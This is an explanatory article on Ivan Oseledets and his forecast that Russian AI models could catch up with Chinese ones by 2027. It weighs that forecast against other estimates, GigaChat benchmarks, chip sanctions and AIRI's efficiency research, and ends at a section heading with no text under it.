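# Ivan Oseledets on Russia's Place in the Global AI Race

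## Who Ivan Oseledets is and what he argues

Ivan Oseledets (born 1983) is a Russian mathematician who heads the Artificial Intelligence Research Institute (AIRI) in Moscow and is dean of the artificial intelligence faculty at Moscow State University. He became known for his work in numerical mathematics, which studies how computers can do very large calculations accurately and efficiently. In October 2026 he told the journalist Ilya Sklyuev, in the interview *Иван Оселедец* (Склюев, 2026), that Russia trails China by a few months in building large AI models and could catch up by the end of 2027. He gave reasons for this forecast, which is bold for a country under heavy technology sanctions.

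Oseledets comes from a family of mathematicians. His father, Valery Oseledets, proved a well-known theorem in dynamical systems that carries the family name. Ivan graduated from the Moscow Institute of Physics and Technology in 2006. He then earned the rough equivalent of a PhD in 2007 and the higher Doctor of Sciences degree in 2012, both at the Institute of Numerical Mathematics of the Russian Academy of Sciences. He joined Skoltech, a research university in Moscow, in 2013, became a full professor there in 2019 and took charge of its AI centre in 2021, according to RQC's *Ivan Oseledets*, a speaker's biography for a 2023 physics conference. Skoltech's own page, *Ivan Oseledets*, still lists him as a full professor and head of its Laboratory of Computational Intelligence.

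The conference biography lists him only as a research scientist at AIRI. By the time of AIRI's *Annual report* for 2023, he was chief executive and signed its opening statement. His Moscow State University post is more recent, since the faculty opened in 2025 and admitted its first students in 2026, as РИА Новости reported in *Конкурс на факультет искусственного интеллекта МГУ составил 127 человек* (2026). That autumn the university gave him a permanent seat on a new council that coordinates its AI policy (Николаев, *В МГУ появился Координационный совет по искусственному интеллекту*, 2026). Startup Village's short biography, *Ivan Oseledets*, credits him with more than 200 articles and 20 doctoral students. His prizes include the Russian president's award for young scientists and a research award from Germany's Humboldt Foundation.

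### The tensor train

His best-known result is a way of storing enormous tables of numbers. Mathematicians call a table with any number of dimensions a tensor. A list has one dimension, a spreadsheet has two and a stack of spreadsheets has three. Tables with many more dimensions arise when a quantity depends on many things at once, as in quantum chemistry or financial modelling. A table with 10 dimensions and 10 entries along each holds 10 billion numbers, and an eleventh dimension makes that 100 billion. This rapid growth is known as the curse of dimensionality.

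Some of these tables hold much less information than their size suggests. Suppose that every entry is a product of ten numbers, one for each dimension. Then nobody needs to store 10 billion entries, because ten lists of ten numbers, 100 in all, are enough to work out any of them by multiplication. Few useful tables are that simple. In *Tensor-Train Decomposition* (2011), Oseledets replaced the single numbers in those lists with small matrices, which are two-dimensional tables with their own rule of multiplication:

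A(i₁, i₂, …, i_d) = G₁(i₁) G₂(i₂) … G_d(i_d)

The left side is the entry at position i₁, i₂ and so on in a table with d dimensions. The right side has one matrix for each dimension. To look up an entry, a program picks the matrix for each index and multiplies them in order. The first matrix is a single row and the last a single column, so the result is a single number. The scheme got its name because Oseledets drew it as a line of linked boxes, which looked to him like a train with carriages.

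The width of the matrices, which he calls the rank, determines how much storage the train needs. At rank 5 in the ten-dimensional example, each of the eight middle carriages contains ten 5-by-5 matrices, or 250 numbers. Each of the two end carriages contains ten rows or columns of five, or 50 numbers. The train therefore stores 8 × 250 + 2 × 50 = 2,100 numbers instead of 10 billion, and an eleventh dimension adds only 250 more.

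The rank at each link depends on the table. Splitting the list of indices at that link turns the table into a flat matrix, with the indices before the split running down the side and the rest across the top. The rank at the link is the rank of this matrix, meaning the largest number of rows that can be chosen so that none is a combination of the others. For a table of random numbers, the middle split gives a 100,000 by 100,000 matrix in which no row is a combination of the others, and an exact train would take up about twice as much room as the table itself. The method saves space when the matrices have low rank, or are close enough to it that a small error does no harm.

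Other ways of breaking up a tensor already existed. The canonical decomposition writes the table as a sum of simple products like the one above and can be extremely compact. But finding the smallest number of products is NP-hard, meaning nobody knows an efficient method that works in general, and a best approximation of a given size may not exist. The Tucker format is stable, but its storage still grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. The tensor train avoids these problems. Its algorithm splits off one carriage at a time using the singular value decomposition, a standard routine for finding the best low-rank approximation to a matrix. Oseledets proved that the error is at most √(d − 1) times the smallest possible for any train of the same ranks, or three times in ten dimensions.

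He acknowledged in the paper that physicists already had the same structure, called the matrix product state. He contributed practical procedures for building tensor trains, adding and multiplying them, and shrinking them when their ranks grow. As a demonstration, he computed the smallest eigenvalue of a 19-dimensional operator. The paper spent more than two years in review, and he seemed somewhat relieved in his announcement, titled *Tensor-Train decomposition paper finally published!* (2011).

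### Foundation models and AIRI

He now talks in public about foundation models, large models that developers train on broad data and can then adapt to many tasks. Language models, which write text and answer questions, are the main kind in the Russian debate. The one that comes up most often here is GigaChat, built by Sber, a technology group and Russia's largest bank, which is majority-owned by the state.

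Such a model contains parameters, which are numbers set during training. To train a language model, a program gives it a passage of text, has it predict the next fragment, compares the prediction with the actual fragment, and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. The program repeats this over a vast quantity of text. A model's size is usually measured by its number of parameters. In 2023, AIRI built a system that could discuss images, using a version of GigaChat with 7 billion parameters.

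All this takes compute, the processing capacity developers need to train and run models. Training compute is roughly proportional to the number of parameters times the amount of text, so doubling both takes about four times the compute. Most compute comes from GPUs, chips first designed for computer graphics, which can do thousands of multiplications at once. Developers of the largest models use tens of thousands of them.

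Most of a language model's parameters sit in large matrices, and some of Oseledets's research applies his expertise in compressing matrices and tensors to these models. AIRI's *Annual report* for 2024 describes SparseGrad, a method he developed with five colleagues, which uses a tensor decomposition other than the tensor train to cut the number of parameters that need adjusting when someone adapts an existing model. For the same memory, it did better than LoRA, a common technique for the same job, in tests that included a 7-billion-parameter model from Meta. An earlier method from his group saved 5–10% of the memory used in training, with no loss of accuracy. These gains are useful but modest compared with the savings in the tensor-train example. Oseledets does not present tensor trains as Russia's answer to a shortage of chips. When Склюев asked him where Russian researchers can compete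 with the leading laboratories, he said they can do so everywhere, then picked out the mathematics of machine learning and ways of making neural networks faster and smaller. He mentioned hyperbolic geometry but not tensor trains, which he invented.

AIRI counts 2023 as its third year, which makes 2021 its first. Oseledets wrote that it doubled its staff in 2024, to more than 200 people, and its website now lists 266 employees in 36 research groups. Its publications rose from 146 in 2023 to 236 in 2024, and its papers at highly ranked conferences rose from 38 to 91. AIRI describes itself as a scientific non-profit organisation, but it works closely with industry, especially Sber. Its researchers helped build a health assistant based on GigaChat for the app of Sber's medical company. Sber calls AIRI its research partner and says that the two published 440 papers in 2025, according to *Sberbank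 Summarized the Company's Research Activities in 2025*, from the Альянс в сфере искусственного интеллекта, the Russian AI industry's alliance. Oseledets sits on the alliance's science council, as Skoltech announced in 2024.

So Oseledets has a stake in his own assessment of how well Russia is doing. His institute depends on the belief that Russian research can compete with the best, its closest partner sells a Russian foundation model, and his faculty needs students who expect a future in the field. The October interview appeared in Vedomosti&, which the business newspaper Vedomosti files under "partner" on its website, and part of it deals with AIRI's consulting work for companies. These interests don't make him wrong, and he knows the work from the inside, unlike most outside commentators, but his estimates need support from people with less at stake.

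### The case for building models at home

After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, the United States, the European Union and their allies banned the export of advanced chips to Russia, and many Western technology companies left the country. The Reuters article *Sberbank CEO tells Putin of huge returns on its AI investments* described Russia as having to develop AI "largely alone".

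Oseledets told Склюев that a country should have its own technology for making models, and that ready-made foreign ones are no substitute because access to them can disappear. Russians have already lost access to foreign services since 2022. He also argues that people have to understand how to build models themselves in order to develop the technology further. This second reason does not depend on sanctions. It would apply even to open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, run and adapt, because a country could keep using a downloaded model without knowing how to build the next one.

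He then argues that Russia can do this because it is one of the few countries able to train their own foundation models. Sber's management says much the same. Fabrichnaya and Bryanski reported in *New AI club to bestow nuclear-like power, says Russian tech boss* that Alexander Vedyakhin, the bank's first deputy chief executive, counted Russia among seven countries with home-grown AI and compared the group to the nuclear powers. Vedyakhin focuses on whether a country has a national language model, while Oseledets is more interested in whether its researchers know how to build one.

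Education is the strength he relies on most. Russia has a deep tradition in mathematics and physics, and he says that school is now turning to building models, including "strong AI", meaning systems that could do the full range of intellectual work that people do. A month before the interview, at a youth festival in Yekaterinburg, he had also called the country's level in mathematics, physics and the natural sciences very high, according to Вести.ru's *На Международном фестивале молодежи в Екатеринбурге обсудили возможности ИИ*. He had already written about the goal of strong AI in AIRI's report for 2023, where he said that many Russian teams worked on AI but only AIRI had strong AI as its primary goal, and that he believed it could get there.

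Oseledets accepts that Russia has fewer resources than its rivals, but argues that better methods can make up for some of the difference. He talks of looking for "cunning" ways to optimise. He says that many tasks do not need a huge model, and that models of a given size keep getting better. He wants more work on small models and on systems in which several AI agents divide up a job. The strongest version of his argument is that a shortage of chips matters less when developers are still getting more ability from each chip, and that people with strong mathematical training are well placed to add to those gains.

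Alongside his call for ownership, Oseledets argues that science must stay international, so Russian researchers should keep publishing and stay in touch with colleagues abroad. He says they are not isolated now, but that sanctions often hinder their work and go against the ideals of science. Where foreign venues are closed to them, he wants Russians to set up their own and invite people from other countries. His example is NTIRE 2026, an international competition in image and video processing, where researchers from AIRI and an institute of the Russian Academy of Sciences helped organise a contest on predicting which parts of a video people will look at.

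## How far Russian models are behind American and Chinese ones

In October 2026, Oseledets told Склюев that China was about half a year behind the United States in language models, and that Russia was a few months behind China and could reach parity with it by the end of 2027. A six-month lag means that the follower reaches a given level of ability six months after the leader. If "a few" means three, Russia is about nine months behind the United States.

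Herman Gref, Sber's chief executive, had estimated a longer lag less than two weeks earlier. He put Russia about six months behind China, and China about six months behind the United States (Афонина, 2026, *Греф: Российские ИИ отстают от китайских примерно на полгода*). Gref considers Russian teams equal to Chinese ones in everything except compute, but he said, "I am afraid this lag will persist" (Говорит Москва, 2026, *Герман Греф заявил об отставании российских нейросетей от китайских моделей ИИ*).

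Anton Frolov, who runs Sber's work on generative AI, gave almost the same figures a few days after Oseledets. Фещук (2026), in *В Сбербанке сообщили о темпах и основных векторах развития ИИ-моделей в России*, quotes him as saying Russia is about six months behind Chinese models and perhaps 12 months behind the best American ones, mainly because it lacks advanced chips. He considered this a good result because it put Russia where the leaders had been at the start of the year.

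In late November, the digital minister, Maksut Shadaev, estimated that Russian models were six to eight months behind "leading" ones, without naming a country, according to ПРАЙМ's *Глава Минцифры оценил базовый функционал российских ИИ-моделей* (2026). If he meant American models, he is more optimistic than Oseledets, because Russia would then be at most two months behind China. If he meant Chinese models, he is at least as pessimistic as Gref.

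| Who | When, in 2026 | Behind China | Behind the United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gref, Sber | September | about 6 months | about 12 months (sum of his two figures) |
| Oseledets, AIRI | October | a few months | about 9 months, if "a few" is three |
| Frolov, Sber | October | about 6 months | about 12 months |
| Shadaev, digital ministry | November | unclear | 6–8 months, if he meant American models |

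Oseledets is more optimistic than the people who build GigaChat at Sber, who estimate a larger gap. Sber has a commercial reason to make the gap look small, which makes its estimate more believable. But a company short of chips could also benefit from emphasizing the effects of the shortage. None of the four explained how he arrived at his number.

Alexander Krainov is director of AI development at Yandex, the technology company behind Russia's main search engine. At a cybersecurity conference in September, he agreed with Gref that developing AI in Russia was very hard, as Убодоев reported in *«Сбер» и «Яндекс» признали отставание российской ИИ-отрасли от Китая и США* (2026). Speakers at the conference expected the gap with the United States and China to widen because of a lack of compute, according to Business FM's *Директор по развитию ИИ в «Яндексе»* (2026).

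President Vladimir Putin sounded far more confident at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen in November, where he told business leaders that Russia's "two flagship language models" were among the best in the world (RT, *Путин отметил передовые позиции России в области цифровой трансформации*, 2026). A day later he said Russia had a global advantage in AI, by which he meant energy (Sputnik, *普京：俄罗斯在人工智能领域具有全球优势*, 2026). He argued that data centres will need far more electricity, as much by 2030 as Japan uses now, and that Russia has the hydrocarbons, hydropower and renewables to supply it (Коммерсантъ, *Путин назвал Россию хорошим партнером для желающих развивать ИИ стран*, 2026). That may help Russia run data centres one day, but it doesn't affect how good its models are now.

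The harshest assessment comes from developers and experts who spoke to The Bell, an independent Russian news outlet, soon after the surprise success of China's DeepSeek. They all expected the Russian market to keep lagging, Mironenko writes in *How Russia is losing the AI race*. Valery Babushkin, who wrote a book on designing machine-learning systems, put the gap at "about a generation and a half" and expected high interest rates to widen it.

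In Mironenko's account, Russian companies started late. They had been training separate models for particular tasks, and took general text generation seriously only after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, when Russia was already at war. They had not stocked up on GPUs, which became harder to import, and Western companies that might have rented them out had left. Some of Yandex's senior language-model developers also went abroad. Mironenko also blames censorship, and describes Sber's filter as so strict that it made GigaChat unusable. The article is older than Sber's 2026 models, so its "generation and a half" estimate is weak evidence about the gap today, though most of the causes it lists remain.

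Kirill Chernovol of the Gaidar Institute, a Moscow economic research centre, takes a middle position. In *The U.S. and China have formed a duopoly* (Gaidar Institute, 2026), he argues that the two countries will probably keep their lead because few countries can afford the computing infrastructure, but that Russia could become a "secondary AI power". His evidence is a count of cloud clusters with AI chips: 27 in China, 22 in the United States and about seven in Russia, which is similar to Japan or Singapore. The count doesn't account for the size of each cluster, and it puts China ahead of the United States, so it is a poor guide to who can train the best model.

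### How GigaChat works

An ordinary "dense" language model uses all its parameters on every token, which is a word or piece of a word. GigaChat is a mixture of experts, which uses only some of its parameters on each token. Most of its layers contain many small networks, known as experts. Another small network, the router, scores the experts for each token and sends the token to the few with the highest scores. The layer then combines their outputs. The division of labour among the experts emerges in training, so nobody assigns them subjects such as law or chemistry.

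The computation for each token depends on the number of active parameters, while the memory needed depends on the total number. A mixture-of-experts model can therefore store a great deal while needing fairly little computation to train and run, as long as its owner has enough memory to hold the whole model.

*GigaChat Family* (GigaChat team, 2025) describes a small open-weight mixture-of-experts model with 20 billion parameters, of which about 3.3 billion are active at a time. Each expert layer has 64 experts that a router chooses from and two more that process every token. In the team's experiments, this design trained twice as fast as a dense model of similar size and responded with 40% less delay.

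The team also made its own tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, after trying more than a hundred candidates. A tokenizer designed mainly for English tends to split Russian words into many small pieces, so the model needs more steps to process the same sentence. Even so, about 64% of the web text in GigaChat's training data was English and 26% was Russian.

Sber's 2026 models are much larger. According to their model cards, GigaChat 3.1 Ultra has 702 billion parameters, with 36 billion active, and its successor, GigaChat 3.5 Ultra, has 432 billion, with 28 billion active. The newer model also processes long texts differently. A standard model stores data on every earlier token and reads all of it at each step, so long documents take up a lot of memory. GigaChat 3.5 replaces this mechanism in some of its layers with one that keeps a running summary of fixed size, and needs about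 a quarter as much memory per token as before. Sber trains these models itself, but some of the design comes from China. For example, DeepSeek invented the compressed format that both versions use to store data on earlier tokens.

### What the scores show

In Russian, GigaChat was already close to good foreign models in 2025. On MERA, a set of Russian-language tests, the GigaChat team reported a score of 67.0% for GigaChat 2 MAX, its best model at the time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had 68.2%, DeepSeek V3 67.7% and GPT-4o 64.2%, while people scored 85.2%. GigaChat did best on arithmetic and on questions from Russia's school-leaving exam.

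The small open-weight model was much weaker, especially at programming. It solved 38% of the problems in a standard coding test, while Qwen 2.5, a Chinese model with 7 billion parameters, solved 85%. The team acknowledged that its models lacked the advanced reasoning of DeepSeek R1, which works through a problem at length before answering.

For 2026, the most useful comparison is between GigaChat 3.5 Ultra and DeepSeek V3.2, which came out in December 2025. These are some of the results on GigaChat 3.5's card, with higher scores being better:

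| Test | GigaChat 3.1 Ultra | GigaChat 3.5 Ultra | DeepSeek V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixing faults in real software (SWE-bench Verified) | 8.6 | 42.6 | 44.8 |
| Working in a computer's command line (Terminal-Bench 2) | 9.0 | 13.5 | 29.2 |
| Serving customers with software tools (TAU2-bench) | 41.9 | 68.7 | 66.0 |
| Difficult general knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | 73.6 | 75.7 | 81.1 |
| Mathematics (MATH 500) | 83.0 | 86.0 | 91.4 |
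| Russian-language tests (MERA) | 71.2 | 67.3 | 61.7 |
| Average of all 15 tests on the card | 46.2 | 60.1 | 61.0 |

GigaChat's average is only 0.9 points behind DeepSeek's because the Russian tests narrow the gap. On the six tests whose names mark them as Russian, GigaChat averages 69.5 and DeepSeek 67.8. On the eight standard international tests, GigaChat averages 51.7 and DeepSeek 54.7. Doing well in Russian is a reasonable aim for a Russian company, but a race between countries to build the most capable model depends more on coding, mathematics and long tasks, where GigaChat is mostly behind.

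By then DeepSeek had also released a newer generation, V4. Sber compares GigaChat's base model, the version not yet trained to follow instructions, with the base model of V4 Flash. GigaChat's scores higher on average in general knowledge, mathematics and code, which is a good sign for the expensive first stage of training. But V4 Flash is a light model, and Sber compares finished models only up to V3.2. Sber also describes GigaChat 3.5 as an "instant" model, meaning that it answers without long reasoning first. The strongest American and Chinese models do reason, so GigaChat can match another instant model and still be much further behind the best ones.

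Nearly all these numbers come from Sber, and so do some of the tests. *Eye of Judgement* (Martynov, Mordasheva et al., 2025) introduced the Pollux benchmark, and most of the researchers who created it work at Sber. One of them, Alena Fenogenova, also supervised research on GigaChat and was the lead author of the paper that introduced MERA. The GigaChat team submitted the entry for GigaChat 3.1 on MERA's leaderboard. None of this means the scores are wrong, and since the 2026 models are open-weight, anyone with enough hardware can check them.

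Skoltech also tested GigaChat, though the university isn't completely independent because of its long connection with Oseledets. Its professors wrote 500 new multiple-choice questions on computer science, and GigaChat answered 76.9% of them correctly, according to Skoltech's *GigaChat passed a knowledge test in mathematics and computer science*. New questions are valuable because a model can't have seen them in training. But without foreign models' scores on the same questions, we can't tell from this result how long the lag is.

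### Home-grown and adapted models

A Russian company can also start from a foreign open-weight model and train it further on Russian text. This lets it skip most of pre-training, the first and most expensive stage, in which a model learns language and general knowledge. Many Russian companies use Chinese models this way.

A Russian model adapted from a Chinese one starts with the abilities of the original, so it can trail China by only the few weeks or months that the extra training takes. It can score very well even if no one in Russia knows how to build the original. Oseledets's case rests on that knowledge, so only models trained from scratch can count as evidence for it.

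GigaChat is the main Russian model that was fully pre-trained. Yandex has at least one too, since *T-pro 2.0* (2025) describes YandexGPT-5-Lite, a small open-weight model with 8 billion parameters, as fully pre-trained. It is harder to tell whether Yandex's larger models were. The GigaChat team, a competitor, complained in 2025 that the YandexGPT family lacked transparency about its design and training. If the second of the two world-class models Putin claimed is Yandex's, as seems likely, his claim rests largely on GigaChat.

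Among small models, adapting an existing model has often given better results than training one from scratch. In the MERA results from 2025, a Russian version of Qwen 2.5 with 7 billion parameters scored 53.6%, and another adapted model, T-lite, scored 55.2%. GigaChat's open-weight model scored 51.2%, though it used fewer active parameters. *Gamayun's Path to Multilingual Mastery* (2025) reports a counterexample, a model with 1.5 billion parameters that was trained from scratch and scored 38.1% on MERA. It beat every model of its size in the comparison, most of them adaptations, and the next best scored 36.8%.

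Frolov defended Sber's more expensive choice in an interview with TNGlobal, an Asian technology news site. He compared adapting someone else's model to modifying a finished program without its source code, and said the extra training damages the model's original knowledge. Like Oseledets, he worries about losing access, and he added that foreign developers might decide not to release a new version. A country that relied on adaptation could then fall behind quickly, even if its lag had been small.

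### The parity forecast

To reach parity, Russia has to improve faster than China, and it's possible to work out how much faster. Suppose that China keeps progressing at a steady rate, and measure ability in months of Chinese progress. From the start of October 2026 to the end of 2027 is 15 months, so China moves forward by 15. Russia starts L months behind and has to cover 15 + L in the same time. Its speed relative to China's must therefore be:

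(15 + L) / 15

If Russia is three months behind China, which is a fair reading of Oseledets's estimate, it has to progress 1.2 times as fast. If it is six months behind, which is Gref's figure, it has to progress 1.4 times as fast. At the same speed as China it would never catch up, which is roughly what Gref fears. Progressing 1.1 times as fast wouldn't be enough either, because a three-month lag would take two and a half years to close and a six-month lag would take five.

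Followers can read what the leaders publish, avoid their dead ends and copy what works, and Frolov told Фещук that being behind lets Russian developers spend much less. GigaChat's recent progress is also encouraging. Across the 11 tests with scores for both models on GigaChat 3.1's card, it averaged 66.6% and DeepSeek's March 2025 model averaged 64.8%. On a different set of tests, GigaChat 3.5 came within a point of DeepSeek's December 2025 model. Sber released both GigaChats in 2026, so it covered roughly eight months of DeepSeek's progress in less than a year. This is consistent with Sber keeping pace or gaining a little, but the comparison is far too rough to show whether it is moving at the same speed as DeepSeek or 1.4 times as fast.

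A follower's advantages shrink as it catches up because there is less left to copy, so the last few months of the gap are probably the hardest to close. Gref's explanation for the lag also suggests that catching up will be hard. He says that the winner is whoever can run the most experiments at once, and Chinese companies have the compute to run more of them. Parity with China also means matching whichever Chinese developer is best at the end of 2027, which may not be DeepSeek. Parity by then is possible if Oseledets is right about the present gap and Russia speeds up soon, but it looks unlikely if Gref and Frolov are right.

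### Practical applications

Oseledets told Склюев that Russia is already among the leaders in practical applications of AI, and pointed to its mass adoption in Russian medicine.

One of his examples is a system for SberHealth, Sber's medical company. His colleagues staged conversations between two doctors, one of whom played a patient with a particular diagnosis. They collected about 2,000 chains of reasoning from these conversations and used them to build the system, which had six stages and 16 AI agents and was in service in 2025. This is a sensible way to capture how doctors think, which medical records often leave out. But a claim to be among the leaders needs a comparison with other countries, such as how many doctors use AI or how much it improves diagnosis, and he didn't offer one.

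He cited better figures for CADENA, an engineering tool that AIRI developed with Sber and others. It turns a scan of a machine part into a computer model that engineers can edit, checking the model against the part's shape after each step. On a specialised test it recovered 91% of the volume, compared with 71% for leading foreign models and 75% for other specialised ones. Oseledets cautioned that his examples were comparisons on particular tasks and tests.

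Though pessimistic about language models, Mironenko credits Russia with its own self-driving technology, a search engine that rivals Google and voice assistants that hold a conversation better than Alexa or Siri. Russian companies can clearly turn AI into products that people use, and many uses don't need the best model in the world. Shadaev thinks Russian models already meet the market's expectations for basic functions, and that very advanced users are the ones who want more. Maxim Oreshkin, deputy head of the presidential administration, answered Gref in September by arguing that how people use a model now matters more than further gains in its quality.

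This makes the claim about applications more plausible than the parity forecast, but it also weakens the link between them. A hospital or factory can build a good product on an adapted Chinese model, so success in applications is weak evidence that Russia can build its own foundation models.

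## Chips under sanctions and efficiency as a substitute

Nvidia, the American company whose GPUs most AI developers use, can't legally sell any of them to Russia, including AI chips such as the H100 and H200. Nvidia chips still reach the country through parallel imports, in which a trader buys goods in a third country and brings them in without the maker's consent. The Russian government allows this for brands on an official list.

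This channel narrowed sharply in 2026. According to figures from the company Kodik in CNews' *Российский бизнес ищет новые каналы поставок GPU-серверов* (2026), the number of GPU servers arriving this way fell from thousands in 2024 to tens in 2026, and delivery times rose from two months to six. Oleg Lyubimov, head of the cloud company Selectel, said that Nvidia began tracking shipments more closely in the middle of the year. Antipov (2026) reported in *Серверы с NVIDIA для российского ИИ подорожали до миллиона долларов* that suppliers can still get an AI server into Russia, but that it now costs at least $1 million, compared with $450,000–500,000 in the United States. Memory has become much more expensive everywhere, so the price difference mostly reflects the cost of getting round the export controls.

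The Russian government made the shortage worse. In May the trade ministry took about two dozen foreign computer brands off the parallel-import list, which raised costs for data centres in particular, according to ServerNews' *Власти России собираются упростить импорт IT-оборудования для ЦОД* (2026). CNews, in *Закрученные гайки привели к дефициту «железа» и памяти в России* (2026), blamed the same order for a lack of memory and other hardware. By October officials were working to relax the order.

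An AI server usually holds eight GPUs, so 10,000 GPUs would take 1,250 servers and cost at least $1.25 billion in Russia, about twice the American price. Supply may be a tighter limit than money. If Kodik's figure is right, this year's parallel imports come to fewer than 100 servers, or 800 GPUs, while developers of the largest models use tens of thousands. But the figure comes from only one company and leaves out chips that were already in the country. Those older chips have helped limit the effect on customers so far. Lyubimov estimated that cloud prices rose by only 10–15% in a year when server prices more than doubled, and the head of the data-centre industry's association attributed this to competition and to equipment that providers had bought earlier.

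Moscow State University, where Oseledets is a dean, got its AI supercomputer, MSU-270, before chip supplies tightened. The machine started work in 2024. The science news outlet T-invariant reported that its builders had bought Nvidia chips through a Chinese company. According to the outlet's article *“Sovereign” AI on Chinese Chips*, the tender documents listed every component under a fictitious brand, Solar Peak, but the specifications of the cables, nodes and modules matched Nvidia products. The link to Nvidia is therefore an inference from paperwork, though a convincing one. T-invariant's sources also say that only a small group at the university can use the machine.

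### Chinese and Russian alternatives

In May 2026, during Putin's visit to China, Gref told state television that Sber hoped to use Chinese chips for GigaChat, as Bryanski reported for Reuters. He didn't name a chip, but the most likely candidate is Huawei's Ascend 950 family. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent, three of China's biggest internet companies, want it too. ByteDance has ordered $5.6 billion worth of one version, the 950PR, according to Tom's Hardware's *Russia's Sberbank wants Chinese chips for its GigaChat AI*. Huawei aimed to make 750,000 of the 950PR chips in 2026, but its manufacturer loses many to defects and takes about eight months to finish each batch. Sber, which is under sanctions, would have to compete with Huawei's best Chinese customers for a limited supply.

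The 950PR is also ill-suited to training, because Huawei designed it mainly for running models, a task at which it falls between Nvidia's H100 and H200. Tom's Hardware didn't expect Huawei's training version, the 950DT, to ship before the last quarter of 2026. Sber would need large numbers of both chips to move GigaChat entirely to Chinese hardware. For now it relies on stockpiled Western GPUs, Chinese chips and some Russian equipment.

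VTB, another state-owned bank, began installing Chinese GPUs in March 2026. Its deputy president, Vadim Kulik, said they worked reliably with the bank's existing systems. But an engineer familiar with how Russia's top supercomputers are built told T-invariant that creating models on Chinese chips is much harder than running them, and mentioned problems with adapting software.

Russia has no competitive AI chip of its own. Its chipmakers hope to reach 65-nanometre production by 2030, which would put them roughly 25 years behind the leaders. In January Sber bought 41.9% of Element, the country's largest electronics producer, but Element mostly makes parts for defence and industry. Because of the lack of Russian GPUs, a government working group in October proposed allowing foreign ones in critical infrastructure and state information systems, according to CNews' *Иностранные графические процессоры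 допустят к работе на критической инфраструктуре* (2026).

### Why compute could decide the race

Nobody can reliably predict which changes to a model's design or training will improve it. Developers therefore train small trial versions, compare the results and keep the best ideas. If one useful trial takes 100 GPUs for a week, a company with 10,000 spare GPUs can test 100 ideas in that week, while a company with 1,000 can test ten. This advantage is behind Gref's remark that whoever runs the most experiments wins, which he made at a Sber conference covered by Говорит Москва.

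Frolov of Sber blames Russia's lag mainly on a shortage of advanced chips, which he told Feshchuk the Americans have in effect monopolised. He considers his researchers a match for the best teams in the world. Krainov of Yandex also expects unequal access to compute to leave Russia behind, according to Business FM. Executives at both companies have a reason to stress the problem, since they could gain from state help with buying equipment. But Sber and Yandex are competitors, and the prices and import figures support their claims.

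### Oseledets's answer

Oseledets told Sklyuev that Russia could make up for its limited compute with small models, systems of several agents, compression and faster computation. Developers commonly store each parameter in two bytes, so a model with 1.7 billion parameters takes up 3.4 gigabytes and fits on an ordinary laptop. GigaChat 3.5 Ultra, with 432 billion parameters, would take up 864 gigabytes at the same precision. Storing its parameters would require 11 H100s with 80 gigabytes of memory each. Compression can shrink a model further by storing each parameter less precisely. At half a byte per parameter, the small model takes up 0.85 gigabytes, though this usually lowers its quality somewhat. A small model also does less computation for each word, which matters for systems of agents because they may call a model dozens of times to finish one job.

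Oseledets's two examples of efficient methods are CADENA and OCC-RAG, and his caveat about particular tasks and tests applies to both.

### CADENA

Most earlier systems for turning a scanned part into an editable program write the whole program in one go, so an early mistake carries through to the end. *CADENA* (Kabisov, Savrasov and colleagues, 2026) adds one operation at a time, such as cutting a hole or rounding an edge, and builds the result before choosing the next. At each step it works from a picture that overlays the target and the unfinished part from eight angles, with missing material in green and excess material in red. The model trained on about 20 million of these steps, taken from artificial parts, and then on about 4,000 shapes, with rewards for matching the target's volume. This last stage needed only three processors.

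The 91% that Oseledets quoted from the BenchCAD test measures overlap, which is the volume that the copy and the target share, divided by the volume that at least one of them fills. A copy that covered the whole target but added 10% extra material would score 1/1.1, or about 91%. The foreign model at 71% was OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and the specialised one at 75% came from BenchCAD's creators.

Kabisov and colleagues warn against reading these scores as a ranking, because CADENA had a large advantage. The other models worked from one image with four views of the part, whereas CADENA had the complete three-dimensional shape and could measure how well each of its attempts overlapped with it, then submit the best one. Extra help also makes a big difference to general-purpose models. Claude Opus 5 scored only 37% from the image alone, but 82% when Anthropic gave it tools and more computing time.

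The comparison with other specialised systems is better evidence for the method. On 3,396 real mechanical parts, CADENA scored 67 out of 100 for reproducing the right surfaces, and the best of five other systems scored 55. The team assembled this test and designed its scoring, but CADENA also came first on nearly every measure in three older collections of parts. CADENA seems to be a real advance in a narrow field, but the 20-point lead over the best foreign models exaggerates its size.

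### OCC-RAG and AIRI's agent model

The second example is OCC-RAG, a pair of small open-weight models that answer questions from a text supplied with the question, such as a company's documents. Savkin, Goncharov and colleagues, including Oseledets, describe the models in *OCC-RAG* (2026). They wanted the models to reason well without having to store much knowledge of the world. They trained them on about three million questions, each with relevant passages, misleading passages and a worked line of reasoning. Some questions could not be answered from the passages, and the models had to learn to say so.

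One of their tests puts false facts into the text. If the text is changed so that Charles de Gaulle is the first president of the United States, the model should answer "Charles de Gaulle", because it is meant to report what is in the text. The table gives scores on this test and two others, where higher is better. Qwen3, a Chinese family of models, is in its slower "thinking" mode.

| Model and number of parameters | Combining several facts (MuSiQue) | Keeping to the text (ConFiQA) | Declining when the answer is missing (MuSiQue-Un) |
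|---|---|---|---|
| OCC-RAG, 0.6 billion | 36.6 | 79.9 | 86.9 |
| OCC-RAG, 1.7 billion | 38.2 | 81.4 | 87.2 |
| Qwen3, 1.7 billion | 30.7 | 70.4 | 82.8 |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | 41.5 | 74.1 | 84.0 |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 43.9 | 77.6 | 90.3 |
| Qwen3, 32 billion | 49.3 | 75.8 | 87.0 |

Oseledets said that the two OCC-RAG models perform as well as models two to six times larger. This is fair for how well they keep to a text, where they beat even the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3. Size still matters for combining facts, on which the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 does better than both.

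Most of the training questions came from English Wikipedia, so these scores don't show how OCC-RAG would do in Russian. *Little Brains, Big Feats* (2026) compared other compact models on questions in Russian and found that larger models generally gave better answers, but that some small ones were good enough for working from documents.

AIRI followed OCC-RAG in November 2026 with OCC-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model for agents. It can search for information over several steps, use outside tools and talk to the user as it works. Users can switch off its written reasoning to get faster answers. AIRI reports that OCC-4B beats a Qwen3.5 model of the same size on ten specialised tests, according to CNews' *AIRI представил экономичную текстовую модель для агентных задач* (2026). This is a more modest achievement than beating a larger model, but it is the kind of progress Oseledets means when he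 says that models of a given size keep getting better.

### Rivals can use the same methods

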